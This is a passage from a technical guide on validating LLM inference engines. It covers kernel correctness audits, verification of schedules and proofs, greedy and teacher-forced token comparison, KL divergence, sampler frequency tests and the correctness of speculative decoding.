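| is correct on an input built to expose a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| returns identical bits in five runs and doesn't reuse its output memory | 4.9% |
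| leaves its output on the same device as its input | 1.8% |
| computes correct gradients | not applicable |
| fits the GPU's limits on registers and memory | not applicable |

The rounding bound is about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the relative spacing of numbers in the format and N is the number of terms in the sum. It grows with √N rather than N because rounding errors partly cancel. A tester can calculate it for an operation without first collecting results from a correct kernel.

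Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one gate. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on a second figure, the 39.5% of kernels with failures that would remain at any tolerance. These failures are missing NaNs or infinities, different bits on repeated runs, reused output memory, GPU errors and failure to run. Most of the 39.5% comes from the NaN gate. Without that gate, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, while the 62.1% falls only to 42.9%.

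They also ran KernelBench's check on the same kernels. At the original tolerance of 0.01, it caught only 9% of the kernels with a violation, accepting 1,487 that failed a gate, and it rejected 14 that passed every gate. With the fp32 tolerance tightened a hundredfold to 0.0001, it caught 23%, so it still missed most of the violations in this collection. The check probably works better on freshly written kernels than these rates suggest, because a similar check had already removed the easy cases from the collection.

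An obvious objection is that the gates are simply too strict. Shah and Shrestha tested this in four ways:

- They ran seven of their own kernels through the gates, and all passed. However, they had used six of the seven to set the thresholds, and the gate for other shapes applied to only one.
- They added errors of known size to correct outputs. On the main gate for values, correct kernels differed from the reference by about 3 × 10^−7, the threshold was 4 × 10^−5, and real errors began at 2 × 10^−3.
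- They compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the original code on 1,030 kernels. The two agreed on 98.5%.
- They examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be broken outright and eight to be wrong only under a tight tolerance, and set aside seven as out of scope.

The hand examination is the most informative of these and partly supports the objection. Only one of the 31 kernels falls under the audit's later exclusions, so the 1,487 probably include some whose failures don't matter. The results also depend on the collection of kernels. Among 213 kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language, 20.2% failed a gate, not counting precision failures. Nearly all of those failed at other shapes, and only one returned wrong values at the original shape.

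Sarkar's study addresses the narrower question of whether better inputs can separate known bugs from correct code. Sarkar wrote nine faulty kernels with typical mistakes and 15 correct ones, then compared each with an fp64 reference on random shapes. The test flagged all nine and passed all 15. On an extended set of 26 kernels, it gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

Sarkar also reports that a fixed-shape check passed all nine faulty kernels, but that check must have been far looser than KernelBench's. It passed a kernel that computes the GELU activation function without its factor of 0.5, and so returns 1.68 where the correct value is 0.84. The softmax kernel with badly filled blocks is better evidence that fixed-shape checks can miss faults, because it is correct at some shapes.

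Li and colleagues audited six existing validators, including KernelBench's, by running them on 716 kernels, some built as controls, and then judging each kernel with separate tests of their own. To set a tolerance, they ran the reference in fp32 and fp64, took the 99th percentile of the differences and multiplied it by four, with a minimum allowance. If the resulting relative tolerance exceeded 0.001, they left the case undecided. They reached a verdict on 569 kernels. Among those that a validator had accepted, 51.7% to 66.9% failed their tests, depending on the validator.

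Most of these failures did not involve wrong outputs. The audit also required kernels to do the core work themselves, and many had called an existing library routine instead. Among accepted kernels in the two main CUDA collections, the share with wrong outputs was 8.4% to 10.1% for the four validators with a tolerance of 0.01, 4.1% for KernelBench at 0.0001, and 4.0% for a validator at 0.00001. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 seems to halve the share of accepted kernels with wrong outputs, with little gain beyond that. The validators differ in other ways too, so the tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

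The two large audits disagree mainly about which inputs to test. Li and colleagues tested only inputs that the task supports and did not judge cases where the reference itself returned NaN or infinity. Shah and Shrestha deliberately included such values in their inputs, and that check accounted for most of their 39.5% figure.

### When strict tests reject usable kernels

Strict checks reject some correct kernels. Li and colleagues found that each of the six validators rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the kernels that passed their audit. Martínez and Sorensen give an extreme example: a textbook matrix multiplication failed KernelBench's matrix-vector task with a maximum difference of 53.5. The kernel added a long row of products from left to right, while PyTorch added them in another order. When Martínez and Sorensen switched the kernel to compensated summation, which tracks and corrects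 rounding error, the difference fell to about 0.03.

They also found five Triton kernels for matrix multiplication that failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. By default, Triton multiplies fp32 numbers in TF32, a faster mode that keeps 10 of the 23 stored fraction bits. All five passed at 0.0001 after a one-word setting forced full precision. PyTorch's documentation recommends TF32 for networks that don't need full fp32 precision, so the faster kernels weren't defective. The tester should decide which mode the server will use and run both the kernel and the reference in it.

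The NaN gate is harder to judge. A healthy model shouldn't produce NaN in normal use, so a kernel that turns NaN into an ordinary number may serve users for months without harm. But if a bug elsewhere does produce a NaN, that kernel hides it, and the server returns plausible text computed from a meaningless number. Shah and Shrestha noticed two bugs in their own kernels only because a NaN reached the output. Infinities, however, do occur in normal use. Many attention implementations give a score of −∞ to tokens that the model must ignore, so an attention kernel has to handle infinities correctly every time.

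A failure at other shapes may be acceptable if the server never uses those shapes. The safest kernel checks its input and raises an error when it can't handle the shape, so that the engine can fall back on a slower kernel. Silently returning wrong values is not acceptable, because a later change to the batch size or model could bring the bad shape into use. The same applies to number formats. Production kernels often replace subnormals with zero on purpose to save time, and Shah and Shrestha left the subnormal gate out of their 39.5%.

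None of these audits ran the rejected kernels inside a serving model, so they don't show how many would have changed a user's reply. A tester can check a particular kernel for this by putting it into an otherwise unchanged reference model and comparing the logits under teacher forcing. It makes sense to require a pass on every shape, number format and range of values recorded from the intended traffic, and to treat failures on other inputs as limits the kernel must enforce.

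### Checking the code without running it

The tests described so far cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Static checks examine the program itself and can rule out some errors for all inputs.

AutoMegaKernel applies this to scheduling. It compiles a model's whole forward pass into one large kernel, which avoids the overhead of launching many small ones. The kernel's work is split into tasks spread over the GPU's processors, and a task may start only when the tasks it depends on have finished. Each finished task adds one to a counter, and a waiting task starts when its counter reaches a set number. Agents can tune this schedule, but they don't write the synchronization code.

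Before anything runs, a validator checks the schedule for deadlocks and races. To rule out deadlocks, it requires that:

- no task waits for a higher count than the counter can reach;
- the dependencies form no loop;
- each processor's queue lists tasks after the ones they depend on.

Races need a different rule, because a counter records how many tasks have finished but not which ones. Suppose three tasks increment one counter and a fourth waits for it to reach two. The first two to finish may not be the two whose results the fourth task needs. The validator therefore rejects such partial waits, along with any read of data that no earlier task is guaranteed to have written.

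Jaber and Jaber tested the validator on 7,160 schedules: 360 from real models, 2,800 with one deliberate fault each, and 4,000 random ones. A separate checker flagged 6,091 as unsafe. The validator rejected all of these and accepted all 360 real schedules. It also rejected 692 schedules that the checker had not flagged. Jaber and Jaber attribute these rejections to real hazards, mainly partial waits, that the checker could not observe.

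The developers chose the kinds of fault in the 6,091 unsafe schedules, so these aren't a random sample of the unsafe schedules that agents will propose. Only for schedules like these can we say with 95% confidence that the true rate of false accepts is below about 0.05%. Jaber and Jaber describe the validator as a set of graph checks rather than a formal proof. The validator also relies on a hand-written program that runs the schedule on the GPU, and on its own code being correct.

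A safe schedule can still compute the wrong model. AutoMegaKernel supports only certain Llama-style models and is meant to refuse others. But it checked only the configuration file when given a version of Qwen2 whose layers add fixed numbers called biases. The file doesn't mention biases, so AutoMegaKernel accepted the model and produced logits that were off by as much as 2.47. Comparing the logits with the reference's exposed the error at once. The harness described in *CAKE* (2026) similarly checks an agent's schedule for synchronization and memory errors before compiling it, but final acceptance requires an end-to-end run.

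Equivalence checkers run both programs on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then try to prove that the formulas match. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) applies this method to a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds. The kernel was equivalent to a simple reference on current GPUs, but it read shared memory beyond the permitted range. Current GPUs tolerate this but future ones might not, and no test of outputs on current hardware would have revealed it.

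Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, can cover more kinds of kernel. In *LARK* (2026), agents write proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch specification, and the proof assistant Lean checks them, so a mistake by the agent makes the proof fail instead of producing a false theorem. The method verified nine of ten kernels adapted from production code. The tenth, a softmax kernel from the open-source project llm.c, has a data race. The race doesn't affect the kernel's output, because the program discards the value involved, so comparing outputs could never find it.

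Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in a language built for proof, using a framework called Kuiper. Kuiper checks memory safety, freedom from data races and the result of the computation before translating the kernel to CUDA. With human review and some guidance, the agents produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. Martínez and Sorensen compare this with ProofWright, an earlier system that adds proofs to finished CUDA code. ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of its kernels for these tasks, but equivalence to the reference for only 14%.

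Kuiper's guarantee depends on the operation. For simple ones such as ReLU, the proof establishes the exact floating-point result. For matrix multiplication, softmax and normalization, it establishes only that the kernel would be correct if computers didn't round, and doesn't bound the rounding error. The textbook matrix multiplication that was off by 53.5 meets this standard, and so does its more accurate replacement. A proved kernel therefore still needs a numerical test to check whether it is precise enough.

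The proofs also assume that the specification describes the intended operation and that the verifier, the translator and the GPU compiler work correctly. A few technical steps remain unproved, and small unverified programs connect the kernels to PyTorch. Speed is the larger obstacle for inference. Martínez and Sorensen say their verified kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA, so an engineer who needs a fast kernel today will usually have to rely on tests.

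## Comparing greedy outputs token by token

Once the kernels and layers pass, the tester can run the whole model and compare the replies it generates under greedy decoding. The procedure is short:

1. Give both implementations the same prompts, as stored token IDs.
2. Let each one generate a reply greedily, with the same length limit and stop conditions.
3. Save the token IDs of each reply, and the log-probabilities of the top few tokens at each position.
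4. Compare the two lists of IDs and record the first position where they differ.

Comparing the text as well as the token IDs can catch a faulty detokenizer, which may turn the right tokens into the wrong text. Comparing the text alone is not enough, because two different token sequences can spell the same words. The exact-match check in vllm-ascend (2025), a version of vLLM for Huawei's AI chips, requires both the IDs and the text to agree.

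An exact match is a realistic goal in fp32. Jaber and Jaber report that AutoMegaKernel reproduced the Hugging Face output of SmolLM2-135M token for token. In 16-bit arithmetic, correct implementations often fail the same test, so the tester needs a way to interpret a mismatch.

### Why one different token changes the rest

Yuan and colleagues show the top candidate tokens at the point where two bf16 runs on the same question diverge. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the run continued with "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have". From then on, the two runs were predicting each next token from different text.

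Greedy replies to the same prompt can differ greatly. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 math problems, once in bf16 and once in fp16. The replies diverged on 59 problems, and on 24 of those they also differed in length. One pair differed in length by 236 tokens, although the limit was 256.

The useful results from comparing two free-running replies are whether they diverged, where they first did so, and how close the choice between tokens was at that position. The share of matching tokens is not a useful score, because one extra word near the start of a reply shifts every later token, and a position-by-position comparison then marks nearly all of them as wrong.

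### When a token flips

Let z(v) be the reference's logit for token v, and e(v) the difference between the candidate's logit and the reference's. If a is the reference's top token, then, leaving exact ties aside, the candidate chooses a different token exactly when some other token v satisfies

e(v) − e(a) > z(a) − z(v).

Du and colleagues prove that the greedy token can change only if the errors on two logits differ by more than the margin, which is the gap between the top logit and the runner-up. Every other token trails the top one by at least that much. If no logit is off by more than half the margin, the greedy choice stays the same. An equal error on every logit cancels out.

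The margin is also the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities at temperature 1, measured in nats. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the first run's margin was ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125 nats, and rounding was enough to remove it. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit of that size can shift the margin by that much.

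Most choices are much less close than this. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) reports the margin at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. The median was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. At 4 nats, the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 0.01% were below 0.001 nats.

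They also measured how much the margin moved when the same model ran on a different type of GPU. In bf16 the median shift was 0.063 nats, large enough to flip many of the closest choices. With 16-bit weights but fp32 arithmetic, it was between 0.00002 and 0.00004 nats.

These two measurements give a rough estimate of how often tokens flip. Below 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin smaller than x is about ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size Δ then flips a token with probability

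p ≈ ½ · ρ · Δ,

where the ½ is there because only a shift in one direction brings the top two tokens closer together. The chance that a reply of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%. A reply of 128 tokens then diverges 33% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens 96% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues tested a fuller version of this calculation against 18 measured divergence rates. The predictions were typically 1.5 times the measured values, which is close for a model that treats margins and shifts as independent. Because p is proportional to Δ, ten times more precision gives about ten times fewer flips, but only identical bits eliminate them.

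### How often correct implementations diverge

The measured rates are high. Each row below compares runs of the same model on the same prompts, and none involves a deliberate bug.

| What differed between the runs | Arithmetic | Replies that diverged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type (A100, L40S, H100) | bf16 | 31% to 100% | Cooper and colleagues |
| Make-up of the batch, same GPU | bf16 | 0% to 25% | Cooper and colleagues |
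| GPU type | fp32 with 16-bit weights | 0% to 0.5% | Cooper and colleagues |
| Number format | bf16 against fp16 | 49% to 100% | Du and colleagues |

The ranges cover different models and tasks, and reply length probably explains much of the spread. The lowest figure for GPU type, 31%, comes from Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice science questions. On competition math, which usually takes longer to work through, the same model diverged on 87% of problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought, diverged on 89% to 100% of problems in every task.

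A tester who required exact matches on long bf16 replies across two types of GPU would therefore reject nearly every correct candidate. Running both implementations on the same hardware and using short replies reduces these false rejections. With fp32 arithmetic, divergence is rare enough that the tester can investigate every case.

Divergence is weak evidence that a reply got worse, as it was in the GSM8K runs at different loads. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on the coding benchmark HumanEval in both formats. Only 26.2% of the replies had identical tokens, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test outcome.

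### Reading the first divergence

The first mismatch is the last position at which both implementations have processed the same text, so their logits are still directly comparable there. If the reference's margin at that position is within the noise floor, the mismatch suggests rounding, while a much larger margin suggests a bug.

AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design*, which describes tools for testing vLLM on Amazon's own AI chips, takes a similar approach. Its plots show the gap between the top two logits at every position, and engineers compare that gap with the spacing between neighboring values in the number format. If the gap is smaller than the spacing, rounding alone could lead to the wrong token.

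Cooper and colleagues' data support the rule. At the first divergence between GPU types, the median margin was 0.125 nats in bf16 and between 0.00001 and 0.00007 nats with fp32 arithmetic. In both cases, the outputs diverged at margins close to the size of the noise. A bf16 candidate that first diverges where the reference's margin is 5 nats is far outside this pattern.

The tester should also note which token the candidate chose, because the quantity to compare with the noise floor is the gap between the reference's top token and that choice. This gap equals the margin only when the candidate picks the runner-up. In the first of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the margin was only 0.125 nats, but the third-ranked token, "need", had a probability of 3.18%. Rounding is very unlikely to make a candidate choose "need", because it would have to close a gap of ln(49.75/3.18) ≈ 2.75 nats.

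Most servers can return log-probabilities, which are sufficient because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each, leaving the gaps unchanged. The *compare-logprobs.py* script from llama.cpp, a widely used open-source engine, collects log-probabilities from two servers through their public interfaces, so it can compare models that the tester can't run on one machine.

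### Cases that break the triage rule

Some correct candidates diverge at margins that look too large, sometimes because the cut-off is set below the real noise. Du and colleagues used 0.001 nats as their threshold for a near-tie, but 29 of the 59 diverging replies had a larger margin, so a tester using that cut-off to find bugs would have raised 29 false alarms. They attribute these flips to rounding error that built up in earlier layers. The coarseness of bf16 may also contribute, since two bf16 logits between 8 and 16 are either equal or at least 0.0625 apart, and any nonzero gap between them therefore exceeds the threshold.

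The number format can have a much larger effect. Du and colleagues estimate that running every linear layer in an 8-bit format moves the model's final internal state about 100 times as far as switching between bf16 and fp16. A quantized candidate can therefore choose a different token from a 16-bit reference, even at wide margins, without any mistake in its code. Some models are also unusually sensitive to the format. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-7B between bf16 and fp16, its output diverged on the first token of every prompt. They link this to how the model was trained.

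A difference in the input can also look like a numerical error. Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, identical settings produced different prompts. This alone caused outputs to diverge on up to 37.6% of problems. Storing the prompt's token IDs and reusing them in each run prevents this.

Bugs that look like rounding are more dangerous. Suppose a fault shifts margins by up to 0.5 nats. It can flip only tokens with margins smaller than that, and some of those margins will lie within the noise. A tester who examined those flips one at a time would dismiss each of them. Counting flips is more informative because the flip rate grows with the size of the disturbance. If 0.3% of tokens flip when the reference is compared with itself, and 0.9% flip when the candidate is compared with the reference,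 something is adding error, even if every flip happened at a near-tie.

In 30 of Du and colleagues' 59 diverging replies, the top two bf16 logits were exactly equal. Two implementations with identical logits can still disagree if they break such ties differently. Requiring both to return the lower token ID removes this source of mismatches.

In doubtful cases, a tester can recompute the last matrix multiplication, which turns the model's final internal state into logits, in fp32 on both sides. If the tokens then agree, rounding in that step probably caused the mismatch. If they still disagree, that is not evidence of a bug, because the recomputation does not reliably restore agreement. When Du and colleagues applied it to near-ties during generation, it restored full agreement for 22 of the 30 affected replies, but the benefit disappeared at a batch size of eight. When every linear layer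 ran in the 8-bit format, it raised agreement by only one percentage point.

For five of the same 30 replies, the flip did not recur when Du and colleagues reran that single step, because it depended on the state of the KV cache. The margin should therefore come from logits saved during the original run.

### Free-running and teacher-forced comparison

A free-running comparison stops being informative at the first mismatch. On most of the models Du and colleagues tested, the median first mismatch came after 34 to 50 tokens, so a 256-token reply that diverges gives only about 40 positions to compare. A harmless flip at position 40 can also hide a bug that begins at position 100.

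Teacher forcing makes all 256 positions comparable. The harness usually takes the reference's greedy reply as the fixed text, so the reference's top token at each position is the next token of that text. The check counts how often the candidate's top token matches it.

However, teacher forcing can bypass code that users depend on. A harness can process the whole fixed text in one prefill pass, which is fast but never runs the decode loop, so it misses bugs in adding entries to the KV cache or recognizing the end-of-text token. AWS's tools avoid part of this problem by feeding in the fixed tokens one decode step at a time, but the candidate still never continues from its own output.

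vLLM's test suite takes a middle course. According to vLLM's *Unit Testing* guide, the suite has two levels of correctness test for models that generate text, both against Hugging Face Transformers. The strict one requires identical text. The looser one requires each side's chosen token to appear among the other side's k most likely tokens.

The looser test accepts near-ties. With k = 5, "know" against "have" passes because each word is in the other run's top five. But the test compares only ranks, so it may also accept much larger errors. In the first of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the fifth-ranked token had a probability of 0.49%, 4.6 nats below the top token. A candidate that chose that token would pass as long as "know" was still among its own top five. Adding a limit on the gap prevents this. As in any free-running test, the comparison is valid only up to and including the first mismatch.

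Neither test is required. To merge a new model into vLLM, a contributor only has to show that the engine can load it with dummy weights. So an agent that reports passing vLLM's required tests may not have compared any outputs with a reference.

Other projects set a limit on how many top tokens may differ. In MaxText, Google's open-source library of language models, a function for comparing two sets of logits lets the top tokens differ at up to 10% of positions by default, although its description gives 5%. Such a limit is hard to interpret without knowing how often correct implementations disagree on the same text.

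AWS addresses this with a three-way comparison. It runs the Hugging Face model in fp32 and in bf16 on an ordinary processor, and the candidate in bf16 on the AI chip. The difference between the two Hugging Face runs shows how much error bf16 causes by itself. The candidate passes if its error relative to fp32 is statistically no worse than that of the Hugging Face bf16 run.

A candidate can also pass by meeting fixed limits on relative error, which range from 1.1% for the five highest logits to 5% for the whole vocabulary. A candidate that exceeds these limits still passes if its errors resemble bf16 noise overall. Overall statistics can dilute a serious error that affects only a few positions.

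### VibeServe's gate

Kamahori and colleagues combined both kinds of test for the Qwen3.5-397B server that their agents built on AMD hardware. The system accepted a change only if the candidate matched the reference's top token at 1,074 or more of 1,088 teacher-forced positions and reproduced five out of five greedy completions.

The teacher-forced test allows 14 mismatches, or 1.3% of positions. To see how strict the other test is, suppose that flips are independent and happen at this permitted rate. A completion of 128 tokens, the limit in VibeServe's test of Llama-3.1-8B, would then match exactly with probability

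(1 − 14/1,088)^128 ≈ 0.19.

All five would match about once in 4,000 attempts. If the completions are that long, a candidate that barely passes the first test would almost certainly fail the second.

A correct candidate might also fail. At the 0.3% flip rate estimated above for different types of GPU in bf16, five completions of 128 tokens would all match only 13% of the time. VibeServe's candidates passed repeatedly, so their completions were probably shorter, their noise was lower, or the five prompts had unusually few near-ties. Prompts without near-ties make a test stable but less sensitive to small errors.

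Five passes are also weak evidence about prompts in general. If 45% of all prompts would fail, five random ones would still all pass 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 45%.

The two tests make up for each other's weaknesses. The teacher-forced test covers many positions and tolerates near-ties, while the greedy completions show whether the server can generate a reply by itself. The greedy completions mattered for VibeServe's engine, which uses speculative decoding and has to restore the model's earlier state whenever it rejects a draft. If the teacher-forced test runs as a single prefill pass, it never drafts or rejects anything, so it would not catch a bug in restoring the state.

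Now suppose that a fault changes the top token at 1% of positions, and that there are no other flips. The effect depends on how the fault is distributed:

- **Scattered at random.** The teacher-forced test would find 11 mismatches on average and pass the candidate 86% of the time. A completion of 128 tokens would avoid the fault 28% of the time, and all five would avoid it only 0.2% of the time. The greedy completions catch what the first test lets through.
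- **Confined to 1% of prompts.** Five random completions would miss the fault 95% of the time. The teacher-forced test would miss it too unless its fixed texts happened to include an affected prompt.
- **Confined to late positions.** If the fault appears only after the first 4,000 tokens, short completions can't reveal it however many the tester runs.

If the true rate were 2% and the errors were scattered, the teacher-forced test would pass the candidate only about 5% of the time, so it separates 2% from 1% fairly well. However, it counts every mismatch equally, so 14 flips at near-ties have the same effect on the result as 14 wrong tokens in a row at margins of 5 nats.

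The triage rule can address this with almost no extra computation, because the harness already has the logits. The harness can record the logit gap and position of every mismatch, and reject the candidate if even one gap is far above the noise floor. The positions help because rounding flips occur wherever the text contains a near-tie, so a cluster of mismatches just after each multiple of the cache's block size would point to a bug.

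### Faults that greedy comparison misses

A candidate can match every token and still have large errors in its logits. With a median margin of at least 4 nats, the difference between the top two logits can be off by nearly 4 nats at half of all positions without changing the chosen token. Du and colleagues also measured the internal error at TinyLlama's last layer, which was 1.02 for replies that diverged and 1.14 for those that matched. The matching replies were no more accurate internally, but they had wider margins at the positions measured.

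The probabilities can be wrong even when the tokens are ranked correctly. If a bug doubles every logit, the order of the tokens stays the same and greedy output doesn't change. But for two tokens with a margin of 1 nat, the probabilities go from 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%, and a user who samples gets noticeably less varied replies. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide to validating models on the company's inference engine, recommends comparing logits for this reason.

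Greedy decoding also skips the sampler, the code that applies the temperature and draws a random token. A sampler that ignores the user's temperature or reuses the same random numbers for every request can pass all the tests described here. Finding such faults requires testing the distribution of sampled tokens.

Finally, a match covers only the prompt lengths and batch sizes that the tester tried. DeepSeek's indexer bug had no effect on short prompts, so short completions could not have exposed it. Output can also change with the batch, and some code runs only when many requests arrive together. Five greedy completions can't cover the range of conditions in VibeServe's benchmark for the Qwen3.5 server, which goes up to 192 simultaneous chat sessions and resends the whole conversation at every turn.

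## Testing sampling, probabilities and task accuracy

Greedy tests check neither the exact probabilities nor the sampler, so the tester has to compare probabilities and sampled tokens directly. Task scores are a third kind of evidence and are often decisive for quantized models.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. Under teacher forcing, the harness records the probability that the implementation gives to each actual next token x_t, then computes

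perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens)).

An implementation that gives every token of the text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The tester runs the reference and the candidate on the same text and compares their perplexities. This takes only one log-probability per position.

Perplexity depends only on the log-probability of the token that appears in the text at each position, and errors in these values can cancel. If a candidate's log-probabilities for those tokens are 0.5 too high at half the positions and 0.5 too low at the rest, its perplexity doesn't change. A fault can even lower perplexity, which looks like an improvement even though the candidate no longer matches the model.

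Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. If p is the reference's distribution at one position and q is the candidate's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)).

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so errors at different positions can't cancel in the average. For the logit-doubling bug, which turned 73% and 27% into 88% and 12%, the KL divergence at that position is

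0.73 · ln(0.73/0.88) + 0.27 · ln(0.27/0.12) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The harness should compute KL divergence before top-k or top-p filtering, because filtering can give zero probability in the candidate to a token the reference keeps, which makes the divergence infinite. If the servers return only their top few log-probabilities, the tester can keep the tokens that both servers list and merge all others into one entry, which gives a divergence equal to or lower than the full one.

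The average still hides rare faults. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small shift Δ in the margin produces a KL divergence of about ½ · p(1 − p) · Δ². The median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types in bf16 was 0.063 nats, which gives a divergence of at most 0.0005. Suppose that at one position in 10,000, the reference gives a token a probability close to 1 and the candidate gives it 0.7%. The divergence there is about 5 nats, but it adds only 0.0005 to the average, no more than harmless rounding might. The tester should also record the maximum, the highest percentiles, and separate averages for early and late positions.

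For lossy changes such as quantization, these measures don't show how much worse the replies are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) had a language model judge the output of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity, token agreement and distribution similarity ranked the optimizations differently than the judge did. For example, skipping the last layers for some tokens severely damaged answers to multistep problems but had almost no effect on prose. If a candidate is supposed to compute the same model, though, a divergence above the noise floor needs an explanation whether or not a judge notices it.

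### Checking the sampler against known probabilities

Besides temperature, a sampler usually applies top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It may also apply penalties that lower the scores of tokens already in the text.

The model isn't needed for this test. The tester gives the sampler fixed logits, calculates the expected probabilities separately, draws many tokens and compares the frequencies. For four tokens, the expected results might be:

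| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adjustment | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| temperature 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| top-k of 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| top-p of 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| temperature 0.5, then top-p of 0.9 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0 | 0 |
| top-p of 0.9, then temperature 0.5 | 69.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 0 |

The last two rows apply the same settings in different orders. Lowering the temperature first gives A and B a combined probability above 90%, so top-p removes C. The candidate has to use the same order as the reference.

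Tokens with zero probability are the easiest to test, because drawing one even once proves a fault. For other tokens, the tester has to allow for chance. Over n draws, the measured frequency of a token with probability s has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is half a percentage point for a 50% token and 10,000 draws. That is more than enough precision to detect a sampler that ignores the temperature. For the same token, detecting an error of half a percentage point at four standard errors takes about 160,000 draws. Checking many tokens and settings also produces false alarms, about 50 in 1,000 comparisons at the usual 5% level, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

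Penalties depend on the text so far, so the tester can start from a text that repeats one token a known number of times. The tester can also put a request with a different history in the same batch to check whether penalties leak between requests.

Seed tests should compare requests with each other, because a bug that gives two requests the same random number doesn't affect either request's own token frequencies. For example, if two requests in a batch each choose between tokens A and B with equal probability, they will choose the same token half the time if their random numbers are independent, but every time if they share a random number. Repeating one request with the same seed should also give the same reply, provided the engine is in deterministic mode.

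### Why speculative decoding preserves the distribution

Speculative decoding complicates sampling because a cheap draft method proposes the tokens. At each position, let p be the full model's distribution and q the distribution from which the draft method drew its proposal y. The engine accepts y with probability

min(1, p(y) / q(y)).

If it rejects y, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which gives token v the probability

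max(p(v) − q(v), 0) / Σ_u max(p(u) − q(u), 0).

*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) outlines the proof that the resulting token follows p exactly. The chance that the draft method proposes y and the engine accepts it is

q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

The total chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ_u min(p(u), q(u)), which equals Σ_u max(p(u) − q(u), 0). That is also the denominator of the residual, so the two cancel, and replacements add max(p(y) − q(y), 0) to the probability of y. The sum is

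min(p(y), q(y)) + max(p(y) − q(y), 0) = p(y).

*LoopSpec* (2026) notes that the result holds for any valid q, so poor drafts slow generation without changing the output distribution. With several drafts, the engine applies the rule to each in order and discards everything after the first rejection. If it accepts them all, it draws one extra token from the full model's next distribution.

A small mistake in the rule can pass every greedy test. Suppose p gives token A 60% and token B 40%, while q gives them 80% and 20%. A correct engine accepts A three-quarters of the time and replaces every rejected A with B, so A appears 0.8 · 0.75 = 60% of the time. A faulty engine that draws the replacement from p instead of the residual returns A 72% of the time. Under greedy decoding, p puts all its probability on one token, so the residual is identical to p and both engines return the same output.

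### Faults around the acceptance rule

An engine can implement the rule perfectly and still use the wrong p. The proof needs the distribution that ordinary decoding would have used at that position, after the temperature, penalties and any other adjustments. Engines make many of these adjustments in logits processors, pieces of code that change the scores, for instance to enforce a minimum length or a grammar. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, describe four kinds of fault:

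| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| wrong context | a processor counts unverified drafts as part of the reply |
| wrong state | a processor updates its memory for drafts that the engine then rejects, and never undoes the update |
| late stopping | the engine checks the stop rule once per block of drafts and returns tokens beyond the stop |
| wrong records | the log-probability returned with a token differs from the documented value |

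The first fault was in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp. If a reply is one token short of its minimum length, the engine should still block the end-of-text token. But the processor that enforces the minimum also counted draft tokens, so it lifted the block too early. The second fault was in Hugging Face Transformers, which often supplies the reference, so a tester should keep speculative decoding switched off there.

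With one prompt on a trained model, turning speculation on changed the probability of a particular outcome for the first token by at least 60 percentage points. Ding and colleagues had picked that prompt in a pilot, so the figure doesn't measure how often users would run into the problem.

Their tests compare an engine's output with speculation on and off. A real vocabulary allows too many possible replies to list, so they built tiny random models with vocabularies of 7 to 10 tokens and limited replies to three or four tokens. They could then calculate the exact probability of every possible reply and compare these probabilities with the results of 200,000 draws under each setting. They used a repetitive prompt, "abcdabcdab", because their draft method copies earlier text. If the engine proposed no drafts, they treated the run as inconclusive, which is a sensible precaution for any test of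 an optional feature.

A tester can also use a permutation test, which doesn't need the list of probabilities. The harness pools the replies from both settings, shuffles the "on" and "off" labels many times, and checks whether the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Ding and colleagues found that this test detected each type of fault they compared at least as often as their own method did. The test should include features that processors and stop rules implement, such as minimum lengths, banned words and stop strings, because plain sampling never runs that code.

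### How large a loss an accuracy gate detects

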